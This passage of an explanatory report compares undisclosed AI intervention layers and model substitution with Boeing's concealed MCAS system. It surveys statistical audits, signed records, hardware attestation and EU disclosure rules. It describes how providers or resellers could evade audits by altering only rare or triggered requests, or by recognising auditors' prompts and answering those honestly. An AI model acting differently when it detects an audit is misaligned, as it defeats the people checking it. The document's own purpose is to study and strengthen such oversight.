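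The percentages for the other causes are also hard to compare. The paper reports lack of knowledge in 19 per cent of cases and too much trust in 38 cases, or 12 per cent. Those 38 cases are 12 per cent of the 315 causes that pilots gave, but 21 per cent of the 180 surprises. If the 19 per cent is a share of surprises, as the 63 per cent must be, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. In the survey's question about surprises in general, lack of knowledge did score higher, but only by 3.1 to 2.9 on a six-point scale.

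The two explanations are compatible, since pilots can trust a system too much because they understand it poorly. The choice between them still affects the remedy. If complacency is the problem, operators should check more often. But checking helps only if the problem is visible, and a user who carefully rereads a chatbot's answer won't discover that another model wrote it.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

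Pilots are licensed and train for each type of aircraft. The 737-300 course that Sarter and Woods observed ended with a four-hour simulator check that pilots had to pass. Most chatbot users have had no training, and the provider may change the chatbot at any time. They probably understand its hidden states no better than the pilots understood their aircraft's modes, but the cockpit studies can't show how much worse they do.

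There are also far fewer cockpit modes than possible combinations of prompts, filters and models. Cockpit modes follow fixed rules, so the same mode and conditions produce the same response, and one unexpected response shows a pilot that part of their mental model is wrong. A language model's answers vary by chance, so one poor answer wouldn't reveal which model was active. For a real chatbot, the formal test would have to compare the odds of a good answer in each state.

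The pilots in these studies could find the active modes in the cockpit, even if the information was hard to interpret. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had no such display for one of its systems, and many intervention layers have none either. Better training in where to look would help a pilot who had overlooked a label, but it wouldn't help a developer whose provider doesn't display one.

Automation surprise also requires somebody to notice that something is wrong. It is fairly obvious when an aircraft flies through its target altitude, but a deliberately weakened answer may look like any other. In the *CRiDiT* tests, people's trust often stayed the same when the AI got worse. Counting surprises could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a hidden layer, and the best-hidden layer might cause none.

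Coding agents are more like cockpit automation than chatbots are. They carry out long series of actions without a new instruction for each, while a person supervises from a distance. A mistake can spread through many files before the person sees it, just as an aircraft can drift far off course before the pilot notices. Unlike a pilot, who has to keep flying, a developer can usually stop the agent and restore the old files.

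Aircraft designers had no reason to hide the active mode from pilots, but AI providers sometimes have a reason to hide an intervention, because the person typing may be trying to get around a safeguard. Cockpit researchers showed the problems that poor feedback causes for honest operators, but they never had to weigh those problems against the help that better feedback would give an attacker.

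## What happened when Boeing left a control system out of the pilots' manual?

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a system that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and Boeing left it out of their manual. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Few pilots had heard of the system before the first crash, but Boeing and regulators had told airlines how to respond to it by the time of the second.

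### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose further up when it was already high, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Boeing corrected this partly with software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

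MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots make the same adjustment, called trimming, with switches on the control wheel.

MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for slow flight) were fully retracted, and a sensor's angle reading was above a threshold that varied with speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

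The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS needed a high reading from only one. A broken sensor that always reported a high angle could trigger MCAS repeatedly. Each short correction by the pilot made this worse by allowing another full activation.

Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. It first designed the system for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser about 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, a change it made official in March 2016.

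### Why pilots weren't told

Boeing wanted the MAX to feel the same to fly as the previous 737 so that airlines could move pilots to it cheaply. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* describes an email, found by congressional investigators, warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". In 2016, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. According to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*, Boeing also tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training, which would have cost more.

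Boeing's safety analysis contained a technical argument that could also justify leaving the system out of the manual. Pilots already had a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", one that keeps moving when it shouldn't. They switch off the electric trim with two cutout switches and turn a wheel beside their seats by hand. If pilots would recognise any unwanted movement and follow this procedure, they didn't need to know which system had caused it.

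Boeing had early signs that this was too optimistic. Fortune (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and thought the result could be catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA's interests asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and his instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. The pilots evidently didn't trust their instruments, but nothing in their manual linked those readings to a system that could move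 the stabiliser.

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, but they couldn't have known why the problem had stopped. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation but didn't fully correct the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

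A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They noticed it trimming itself nose-down, and the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and they flew to their destination trimming by hand. These pilots hadn't been told about MCAS either. After landing, the captain reported three warnings to an engineer, but the NTSB's account of that conversation doesn't mention the automatic trim.

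Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design, maintenance and crew problems. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* lists some of their nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training.

### What Boeing and the FAA disclosed

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor, including repeated nose-down trim. It told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. Boeing sent airlines a similar bulletin. Neither document used the name MCAS, but Boeing explained the system in a separate message to airlines.

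Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that pilots got written instructions but no formal training. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions through an electronic document system called Logipad. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, objected that the airline had no way to check whether its pilots had read and understood them.

The documents also had gaps. The FAA's directive didn't mention that MCAS worked only with the flaps up. Boeing's bulletin described a sensor failure "that occurs during manual flight only". MCAS operated only with the autopilot off, but the sensor could fail at any time. Ethiopian investigators thought the bulletin's wording might have led a pilot to believe that switching on the autopilot would fix the fault, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain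 after departure*.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, another MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer had 361 hours in total. The captain had completed the MAX conversion course and his latest simulator check before the Lion Air crash.

The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Lower stabiliser values mean more nose-down trim, and one unit is one degree.

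| Time after the sensor failed | What happened | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's column shakes, and his speed and altitude readings become too low | About 5.6 |
| 0:12 to 0:39 | The captain tries the autopilot three times and asks "What's going on?"; the third attempt works | 5.6, then 4.6 |
| 1:12 | The autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| 1:16 | The flaps finish retracting and MCAS activates for nine seconds | 2.1 |
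| 1:30 | The captain trims up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:38 | MCAS activates again, and the captain trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:54 | The first officer suggests the cutout switches, the captain agrees, and they switch off the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 3:03 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working | 2.3 |
| 4:27 | The crew have turned the electric trim back on | 2.3 |
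| 4:37 | MCAS activates for the last time | 1.0 |
| 5:00 | The recordings end | |

Thirty-eight seconds after MCAS first acted, the crew used the cutout switches, which was the central step of the new instructions. When MCAS sent another command five seconds later, the stabiliser didn't move. But it was still badly out of position, so the crew had to pull on the controls with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) to keep the nose up.

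Investigators estimated that the stabiliser was 2.7 units from where it needed to be. The hand wheel takes 15 turns per unit, so the crew needed to turn it about 40 times against heavy air pressure on the tail. Boeing's bulletin said pilots could use the electric trim to reduce the forces before switching it off, but according to the Ethiopian investigators, that note didn't match the checklist's steps or the way pilots had practised them.

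After about two and a half minutes, the crew turned the electric trim back on, contrary to the instructions. The captain made two brief corrections. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the crash. The Ethiopian bureau named MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but wanted to add that the crew had used too little electric trim and hadn't reduced engine power. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The BEA added that the captain shouldn't have tried to use the autopilot while his column was shaking, and that the two pilots had coordinated poorly. The engines stayed at take-off power because the faulty sensor had also disrupted the automatic throttle, which gave no warning. The aircraft exceeded its maximum speed, which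 the NTSB thought had played a significant role. But in simulator tests, the Ethiopian investigators found the hand wheel extremely difficult to turn even at 220 knots, well below the maximum.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In assessing the risk of a false MCAS activation, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement, trim against it immediately and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if it continued. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in nine seconds at a steady rate, a pilot who responds after three seconds has to correct about 0.8 degrees, while one who takes ten seconds has to correct all 2.5.

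Boeing used these assumptions to classify a false activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It told the NTSB that pilots had tried such activations in a simulator, up to MCAS's maximum authority, and that it had reassessed the risk after the 2016 change. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees at low speed nor repeated activations.

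The tests also omitted the other effects of a broken sensor. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, so the test pilots had one problem to identify. The pilots on the accident flights also had a shaking column and conflicting instruments, and those on Ethiopian 302 had a general caution light too. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how pilots would respond to several alerts at once. In the NTSB's announcement of the findings, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The board recommended that manufacturers account for all the possible alerts when they assume that pilots will respond promptly.

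Boeing had expected the hand wheel to alert pilots, because it turns whenever the stabiliser is trimmed electrically. But earlier 737s had a speed trim system that could turn the wheel automatically, so movement alone didn't mean something was wrong. The MAX had no display that identified MCAS as the cause. An alert that the two sensors disagreed could have helped, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, and it didn't appear on Ethiopian 302.

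### Secrecy or design?

| Disclosure to pilots | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of MCAS | None in the manual or training | Sent to airlines four months earlier |
| Content | None | Symptoms and a procedure, but the FAA's directive omitted the flap condition |
| Event | No MCAS display | No MCAS display |

The design was the more basic cause of both crashes. If MCAS had required both sensors to agree, one bad reading wouldn't have set it off, whatever the pilots knew. Boeing later made that change, limited MCAS to one activation per false reading, and made sure pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the controls. It also updated its manuals and training.

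Nondisclosure probably contributed more to the Lion Air crash than to the Ethiopian one. A crew that knew MCAS activated only with the flaps retracted would have had good reason to leave them extended once the nose-down movements stopped. Still, the crew of the previous flight recovered without knowing about MCAS, so knowing about it wasn't essential. The next crew faced the same fault and didn't use the old procedure, so the earlier recovery doesn't show that Boeing was right to rely on it.

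By March 2019, MCAS was no longer secret, and the Ethiopian pilots responded much as someone who had read the instructions might. But they needed to know more about the forces involved and to have practised the procedure with several alarms sounding. The earlier secrecy may still have mattered, because an open account of MCAS in 2017 would have given airlines two years to ask questions and train their pilots.

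The two causes are also hard to separate. Boeing employees expected that drawing attention to MCAS would bring more scrutiny from regulators, and that scrutiny might have exposed the single-sensor design before the aircraft carried passengers.

### The 2020 Act

In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large passenger aircraft to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. They must also submit safety assessments of these systems, report significant changes, and disclose any handling problem they need software to correct. The FAA must ensure that pilots' manuals describe how each such system operates and what to do if it fails.

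These rules would have covered MCAS, and they require disclosure of what a system does as well as the fact that it exists. They don't require a separate cockpit message each time such a system acts. To address confusion in the cockpit, another part of the Act requires new designs to have an alerting system that helps crews prioritise their responses. Congress later exempted the MAX versions still awaiting certification from this requirement.

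### How far the comparison with AI goes

MCAS resembles intervention layers that companies add to help users, such as prompt rewriting and ChatGPT's safety routing. Boeing added software so that a new aircraft would handle like an old one, and pilots kept a mental model that no longer matched the aircraft. An AI provider does something similar when it keeps a model's name and interface but changes how it handles some requests. In both cases, operators may see the effects without knowing which component caused them, as happened to the Codex subscriber whose session switched to GPT-5.2.

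The comparison is weaker for the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5. MCAS was meant to help pilots fly safely and failed because of bad data, whereas Anthropic built its limit to make some users' answers worse.

The danger is also very different. The Ethiopian crew had five minutes between the first warning and the end of the recordings, and couldn't pause to investigate. Most people who get a poor answer from a chatbot can stop and check it. An AI agent that controls equipment or acts quickly on live systems may leave people less time to do that, so a notice after the event would be less useful.

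Boeing needed the FAA's approval before airlines could fly the MAX, while AI providers can usually add a filter or change a prompt without asking a regulator. Certification didn't guarantee disclosure, since the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the manual. But investigators later used flight recorders to establish, to the second, when MCAS had acted. Outsiders can rarely do this for an AI model.

The biggest difference from the Boeing case is that some AI users are trying to defeat the intervention layer. Telling pilots that MCAS worked only with the flaps up would have created no security risk. Boeing wanted to avoid extra training and scrutiny, which is a much weaker reason for secrecy than an AI provider's need to protect a safeguard.

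## Can outsiders detect a hidden layer?

People who suspect a hidden intervention layer usually have no record of the system's internal operation, only its answers. Camargo's proof shows that they can't always tell a layer from a retrained model using answers alone. They can still use answers to show that two systems behave differently, and most outside audits rely on that.

### Comparing two sets of answers

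Suppose a company sells access to a model that anyone can download. An auditor can run the original, send the same prompts to the company's API, and ask whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from one system. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They measured the distance between the two systems with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

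MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two of the original model's answers to a prompt, q and q′ are two of the API's answers to the same prompt, and k measures how similar two answers are. E is the average over many such pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each system and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The most effective k the researchers tried counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

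In the earlier bleach example, the original model gives a full explanation 90% of the time and a brush-off 10% of the time, while the API does so 30% and 70% of the time. Let k be 1 when two answers open the same way and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the original then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the API match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. One answer from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.72. It would be zero for identical systems.

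Samples vary by chance, so the estimated MMD is rarely zero even for identical systems. To allow for this, an auditor can pool the answers, shuffle them into two new groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the systems are different. In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected about 77 per cent of altered models. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money.

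In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The results describe the market two years ago, and a failed test doesn't show what the company changed or why.

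The method also needs a trustworthy original to compare against. Outsiders can download Llama but not Claude or GPT. For the latter two, an auditor can compare a reseller's answers with the provider's, or this month's answers with last month's. But if the provider has used a hidden layer all along, it affects both samples and the test finds no difference.

### Mixed answers and resold models

A company can make detection harder by altering only some answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed a large Llama model's answers with those of a quantized copy. When the copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the MMD test detected the mixture only about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it wrongly flags an honest company. The formula helps explain this result, because altering a random fifth of the answers in the bleach example reduces the MMD from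 0.72 to 0.72 × 0.2², or about 0.03.

Other text-based checks also did badly. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals. Asking a model its name was unreliable because a one-line system prompt could often make it give a false one.

Log-probabilities carry more information than text. They are the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, and some APIs return them for the few most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and tested whether the average log-probabilities had changed. In tests on small models, this method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with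 $146 for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no way to confirm the changes. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply. The method also works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities, and 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did so. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the companies that didn't offer them in March 2025.

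Auditors have found the most blatant substitutions among resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services by comparing their answers to a set of questions with the typical answers of known models. Eleven endpoints didn't match the model advertised, and two sold as GPT-5 behaved most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of genuine endpoints and missed 5 per cent of substitutes, so its errors are unlikely to explain the eleven mismatches.

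In the same study, all three services appeared to serve the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, was about 37 per cent through them and 83.82 per cent through Google. A test of the model's identity can therefore miss a large change in the service around it.

Resellers may also provide less reasoning than a customer has paid for. To check this without a trusted original for comparison, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, sent each question twice in random order, once at the paid effort level and once at a lower one. If a reseller treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be better, and the chance that the answer at the paid level wins seven times in a row is (1/2)⁷, or 0.8 per cent. Six of the seven resellers they audited failed on at least one model. The method works because a customer can change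 the effort setting, whereas an outsider can't switch off a hidden layer to make the same kind of comparison.

These audits are now cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed 250 requests, which cost less than five US cents in total. They acknowledge that the test can't tell a substituted model from an added tool or some other change to the service, and that a reseller might recognise the auditor's prompts and handle them honestly.

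### Why random samples miss a rare trigger

Most of these audits look for changes that affect all requests or a sizeable share of them. Anthropic's estimate for the hidden limit on Fable 5, 0.03 per cent of traffic, is close to one request in 3,000. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 requests contains no altered ones is

(1 − 1/3,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72

About 72 per cent of such audits would include no altered requests, so even good statistics would find nothing. An auditor would need about 9,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered request, and would then have to recognise its answer among thousands of ordinary ones.

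The last column of this table shows how hard that is. It assumes, as before, that 80 per cent of altered requests and 10 per cent of unaltered ones get poor answers. It also assumes that the auditor already knows the 10 per cent figure exactly, accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the layer.

| Share of requests altered | Chance that 1,000 requests include none | Requests for a 95% chance of including one | Requests to detect the rise in poor answers |
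|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 in 3,000 | 72% | 9,000 | 13 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 144 million |

If the layer acts on one request in 3,000, it raises the share of poor answers from 10 per cent to only 10.02 per cent. An auditor needs about a hundred times as many requests to detect such a rise when a layer acts a tenth as often.

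An auditor can do better if altered answers have an unmistakable feature. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked models for random digits, because models differ in which digits they produce most often. They typically needed about 64 requests to detect a substitute that supplied 5 per cent of the answers, and about 8 when it supplied 40 per cent. In favourable cases like these, the number of requests is inversely proportional to the substitute's share, so a share of one in 3,000 would require about 9,600. If the two models answer similarly, the number is inversely proportional to the square of the share. One in 3,000 is 150 times rarer than 5 per cent, so detection would take 22,500 times as many requests as at 5 per cent.

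Their main calculations assume that the service diverts requests at random. A layer triggered by subject is harder to find because a request for random digits or the letter "x" will never set it off. The 25 prompts in the main test by Gao and colleagues were fragments of Wikipedia articles, and repeating them wouldn't help if none of them touched on the subject. The 72 per cent figure is also optimistic, since it assumes a random sample of the provider's real traffic, which outsiders don't have.

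### Guessing the trigger

An auditor who knows what triggers a layer can find it with far fewer requests than one who doesn't. If half of all questions about distributed training trigger the layer, ten such questions will almost certainly include at least one that does. An auditor who asks only about kernels won't find that layer, however many requests they send.

An auditor who spreads 1,000 requests over 20 subjects has only 50 for each. If each subject's test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one wrongly indicates a layer (1 − 0.95²⁰). A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more requests. A layer may also depend on the account's history rather than the subject, in which case an auditor's new account might never trigger it.

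An auditor who guesses correctly still needs to know what the full-strength answer would have been. Most testers of Fable 5 couldn't find out, because they had no access to Mythos 5. If Anthropic hadn't mentioned the limit, testers would also have had to guess which subject it applied to.

### What happened when evaluators tested Fable 5

Independent evaluators struggled to measure Fable 5 even where Anthropic's safeguards were visible. Depending on how they connected to the model, they might get an answer from Opus 4.8 or a refusal, and they had to decide how to score each. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, says the testing company Vals AI published two sets of results, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports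 scores both with refused questions counted as wrong and with them left out.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refused questions left out | Refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | Not reported | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | Not reported | 55.56% |
| MedQA, medical exam | Not reported | 96.6% | 79.7% |
| PubMedQA, questions on medical papers | Not reported | 81.3% | 65.0% |

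On GPQA Diamond, the choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th, although it barely changed the overall Vals score. The first column measures a service that combines two models rather than Fable 5 alone. The middle column shows how good Fable 5 is when it does answer. The last column is the relevant one for developers who use the API without fallback, because their customers will get the refusals.

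Okonkwo and colleagues compared Fable 5's accuracy on only the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all the questions. A fairer comparison would use the same questions for every model. On MedQA, their method probably didn't give Fable 5 an advantage, because most of the questions it refused or got wrong were answered correctly by all three other models.

The amount of interference also depended on the evaluator's choice of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before launch with fallback switched on, found that about 8 per cent of tasks across its index went to Opus 4.8. The share was 9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but only 2 per cent on a test of office work. Anthropic's own average was fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, refusal rates ranged from 8.0 per cent on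 one set of medical images to 99.4 per cent on a test about diagnosing rare diseases.

Careful testers have misread even documented behaviour. Okonkwo and colleagues logged 1,945 refusals, and the API named Fable 5 as the model every time. They concluded that the fallback to Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had described wasn't operating. But developers have to turn fallback on in the API, so Anthropic's design should have produced those labels. Claude Code did fall back automatically, but it recorded the change of model in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators who didn't search that log could credit Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

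These evaluators could at least count the refusals and switches. If Anthropic had silently weakened the same answers, Vals AI would have had only a single GPQA score, with no way to know how much the safeguards had lowered it.

### Signed records

A provider could give outsiders better evidence by attaching a signed record to every response. The record would name the model and any layers that acted. It would also include a hash of the request and answer, which is a short code calculated from both that would almost certainly change if either did. The provider would sign the record with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key.

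Signed records would help customers who buy through a reseller. Zhang, Zhang and Liu point out that resellers can alter or remove the fields that report the model and the usage. A reseller couldn't alter a signed record without invalidating the signature, and a missing record would be a warning if the provider normally supplied one.

A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. A provider could sign a record that names Fable 5 but omits the steering vector it applied. The record would still be useful if a leak later exposed the vector, because customers could prove that the provider had given them a false account. An ordinary model label offers less protection, and Okonkwo and colleagues treated theirs as only a "best-effort signal".

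### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a customer check what software a provider is running. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. The hardware calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key that the provider can't extract. The customer can then compare the hash with the one they expect.

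Cai and colleagues considered this hardware-based method the most robust defence against secret model substitution. In their test of a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, it reduced total output by less than 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests, although the first token took 16 per cent longer to arrive. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced an answer do not rely on special hardware, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes minutes per proof for a fairly small model.

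Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If a provider attests the model but keeps its prompt rewriter on another machine, the hash will be correct even though the model receives a rewritten question. To rule this out, the provider would have to run every layer between the customer's encrypted connection and the reply inside the protected environment.

A correct hash also doesn't reveal what the software does, so approved software that contains a hidden limit will still pass attestation. Customers can check an open model's hash against the published weights. For a closed model, they learn only that the provider is running the same software as before, unless somebody they trust has inspected it. They must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

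### Audit access

An auditor with access to the provider's code, settings and logs can read the rule that activates a layer and count how often it has acted. If a layer alters one request in 3,000, a log of 30 million requests contains about 10,000 altered ones, enough to check a claim like Anthropic's that false alarms would be rare.

Access to a special audit API is much weaker, because the provider knows which questions come from the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives an example from fairness testing, where an auditor compares a system's decisions about two groups. If the auditor asks 200 questions about each group, the provider could hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. The paper proposes a protocol that keeps the provider from tailoring its changes to the auditor's questions.

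Inspection has limits too. The provider may not show the auditor every system, logs contain only what the provider's software records, and an update the next day can make the findings obsolete. Attestation can address the last problem. If an auditor inspects the software and publishes its hash, customers can check that the provider is still running the version the auditor saw. The auditor doesn't have to publish the trigger, so the provider can keep the details of its safeguards from attackers.

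## What must providers disclose, and what do they disclose by choice?

An auditor can inspect a provider's code and logs only if the provider agrees or a law compels it. The laws in force in December 2026 require providers to disclose some information, mostly documents about a model, and mostly to regulators and business customers. None of the rules below requires a provider to tell the person who typed a request that a filter, a router or a hidden instruction has just changed the answer.

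### High-risk systems in Europe

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of an AI system is the company that puts it on the market, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it in its work. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or score people for credit. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, changes the provider has planned in advance, and how people should oversee the system. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and the instructions must explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

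Suppose a system ranks job applicants, and a safety classifier sends any CV that mentions malware to a weaker model. Someone who defends hospitals against hackers might get an unfairly low ranking. Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider would probably have to tell the employer in the instructions for use that the system is less accurate for such CVs, but it wouldn't have to reveal the classifier's rules. The system's log must record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, so it might show the switch, although the Act doesn't mention changes of model. The applicant would get neither the instructions nor the log. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them, but the explanation comes from the employer, which can pass on only what it knows.

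Article 13 does not apply yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include hiring and credit. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

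### Chatbots and the models behind them

Most chatbots aren't high-risk systems, so different articles apply to them. Under Article 50, a provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, pictures, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The law firm Cobalt notes that the amendments did not change the August 2026 start date for these duties. AKOS adds that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. From these disclosures, people can learn that a machine produced an answer, but not which model did or what happened to the request on the way.

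Another part of Article 50, which seems more relevant to ChatGPT's safety routing, requires organisations that use an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the rule doesn't cover a classifier that checks typed words for distress. It could cover a classifier that analysed the tone of a caller's voice.

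Developers have a right of their own under Article 53, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The company behind such a model must give developers who build on it enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable use policy
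- its release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- how the model interacts with outside hardware or software, where this applies
- the type and origin of its training data.

The list doesn't mention system prompts, classifiers or routers. It is debatable whether the general duty would have covered the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5. One argument that it would have is that developers can't properly understand the model's limitations if they don't know that its answers about training software are deliberately weakened. The argument against is that the duty concerns the model, and Fable 5 had the same weights as Mythos 5, which didn't have the limit. The article also protects trade secrets. The first argument seems stronger, because developers can't buy access to Fable 5 without the layers around it. Even so, Anthropic could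 have met the duty with a general description, and developers still wouldn't have known which answers it had weakened. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more explicit about prompts. Its safety chapter requires a Model Report for each of the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, quotes the relevant measure, which requires the company to specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The measure also lists "providing the system prompt".

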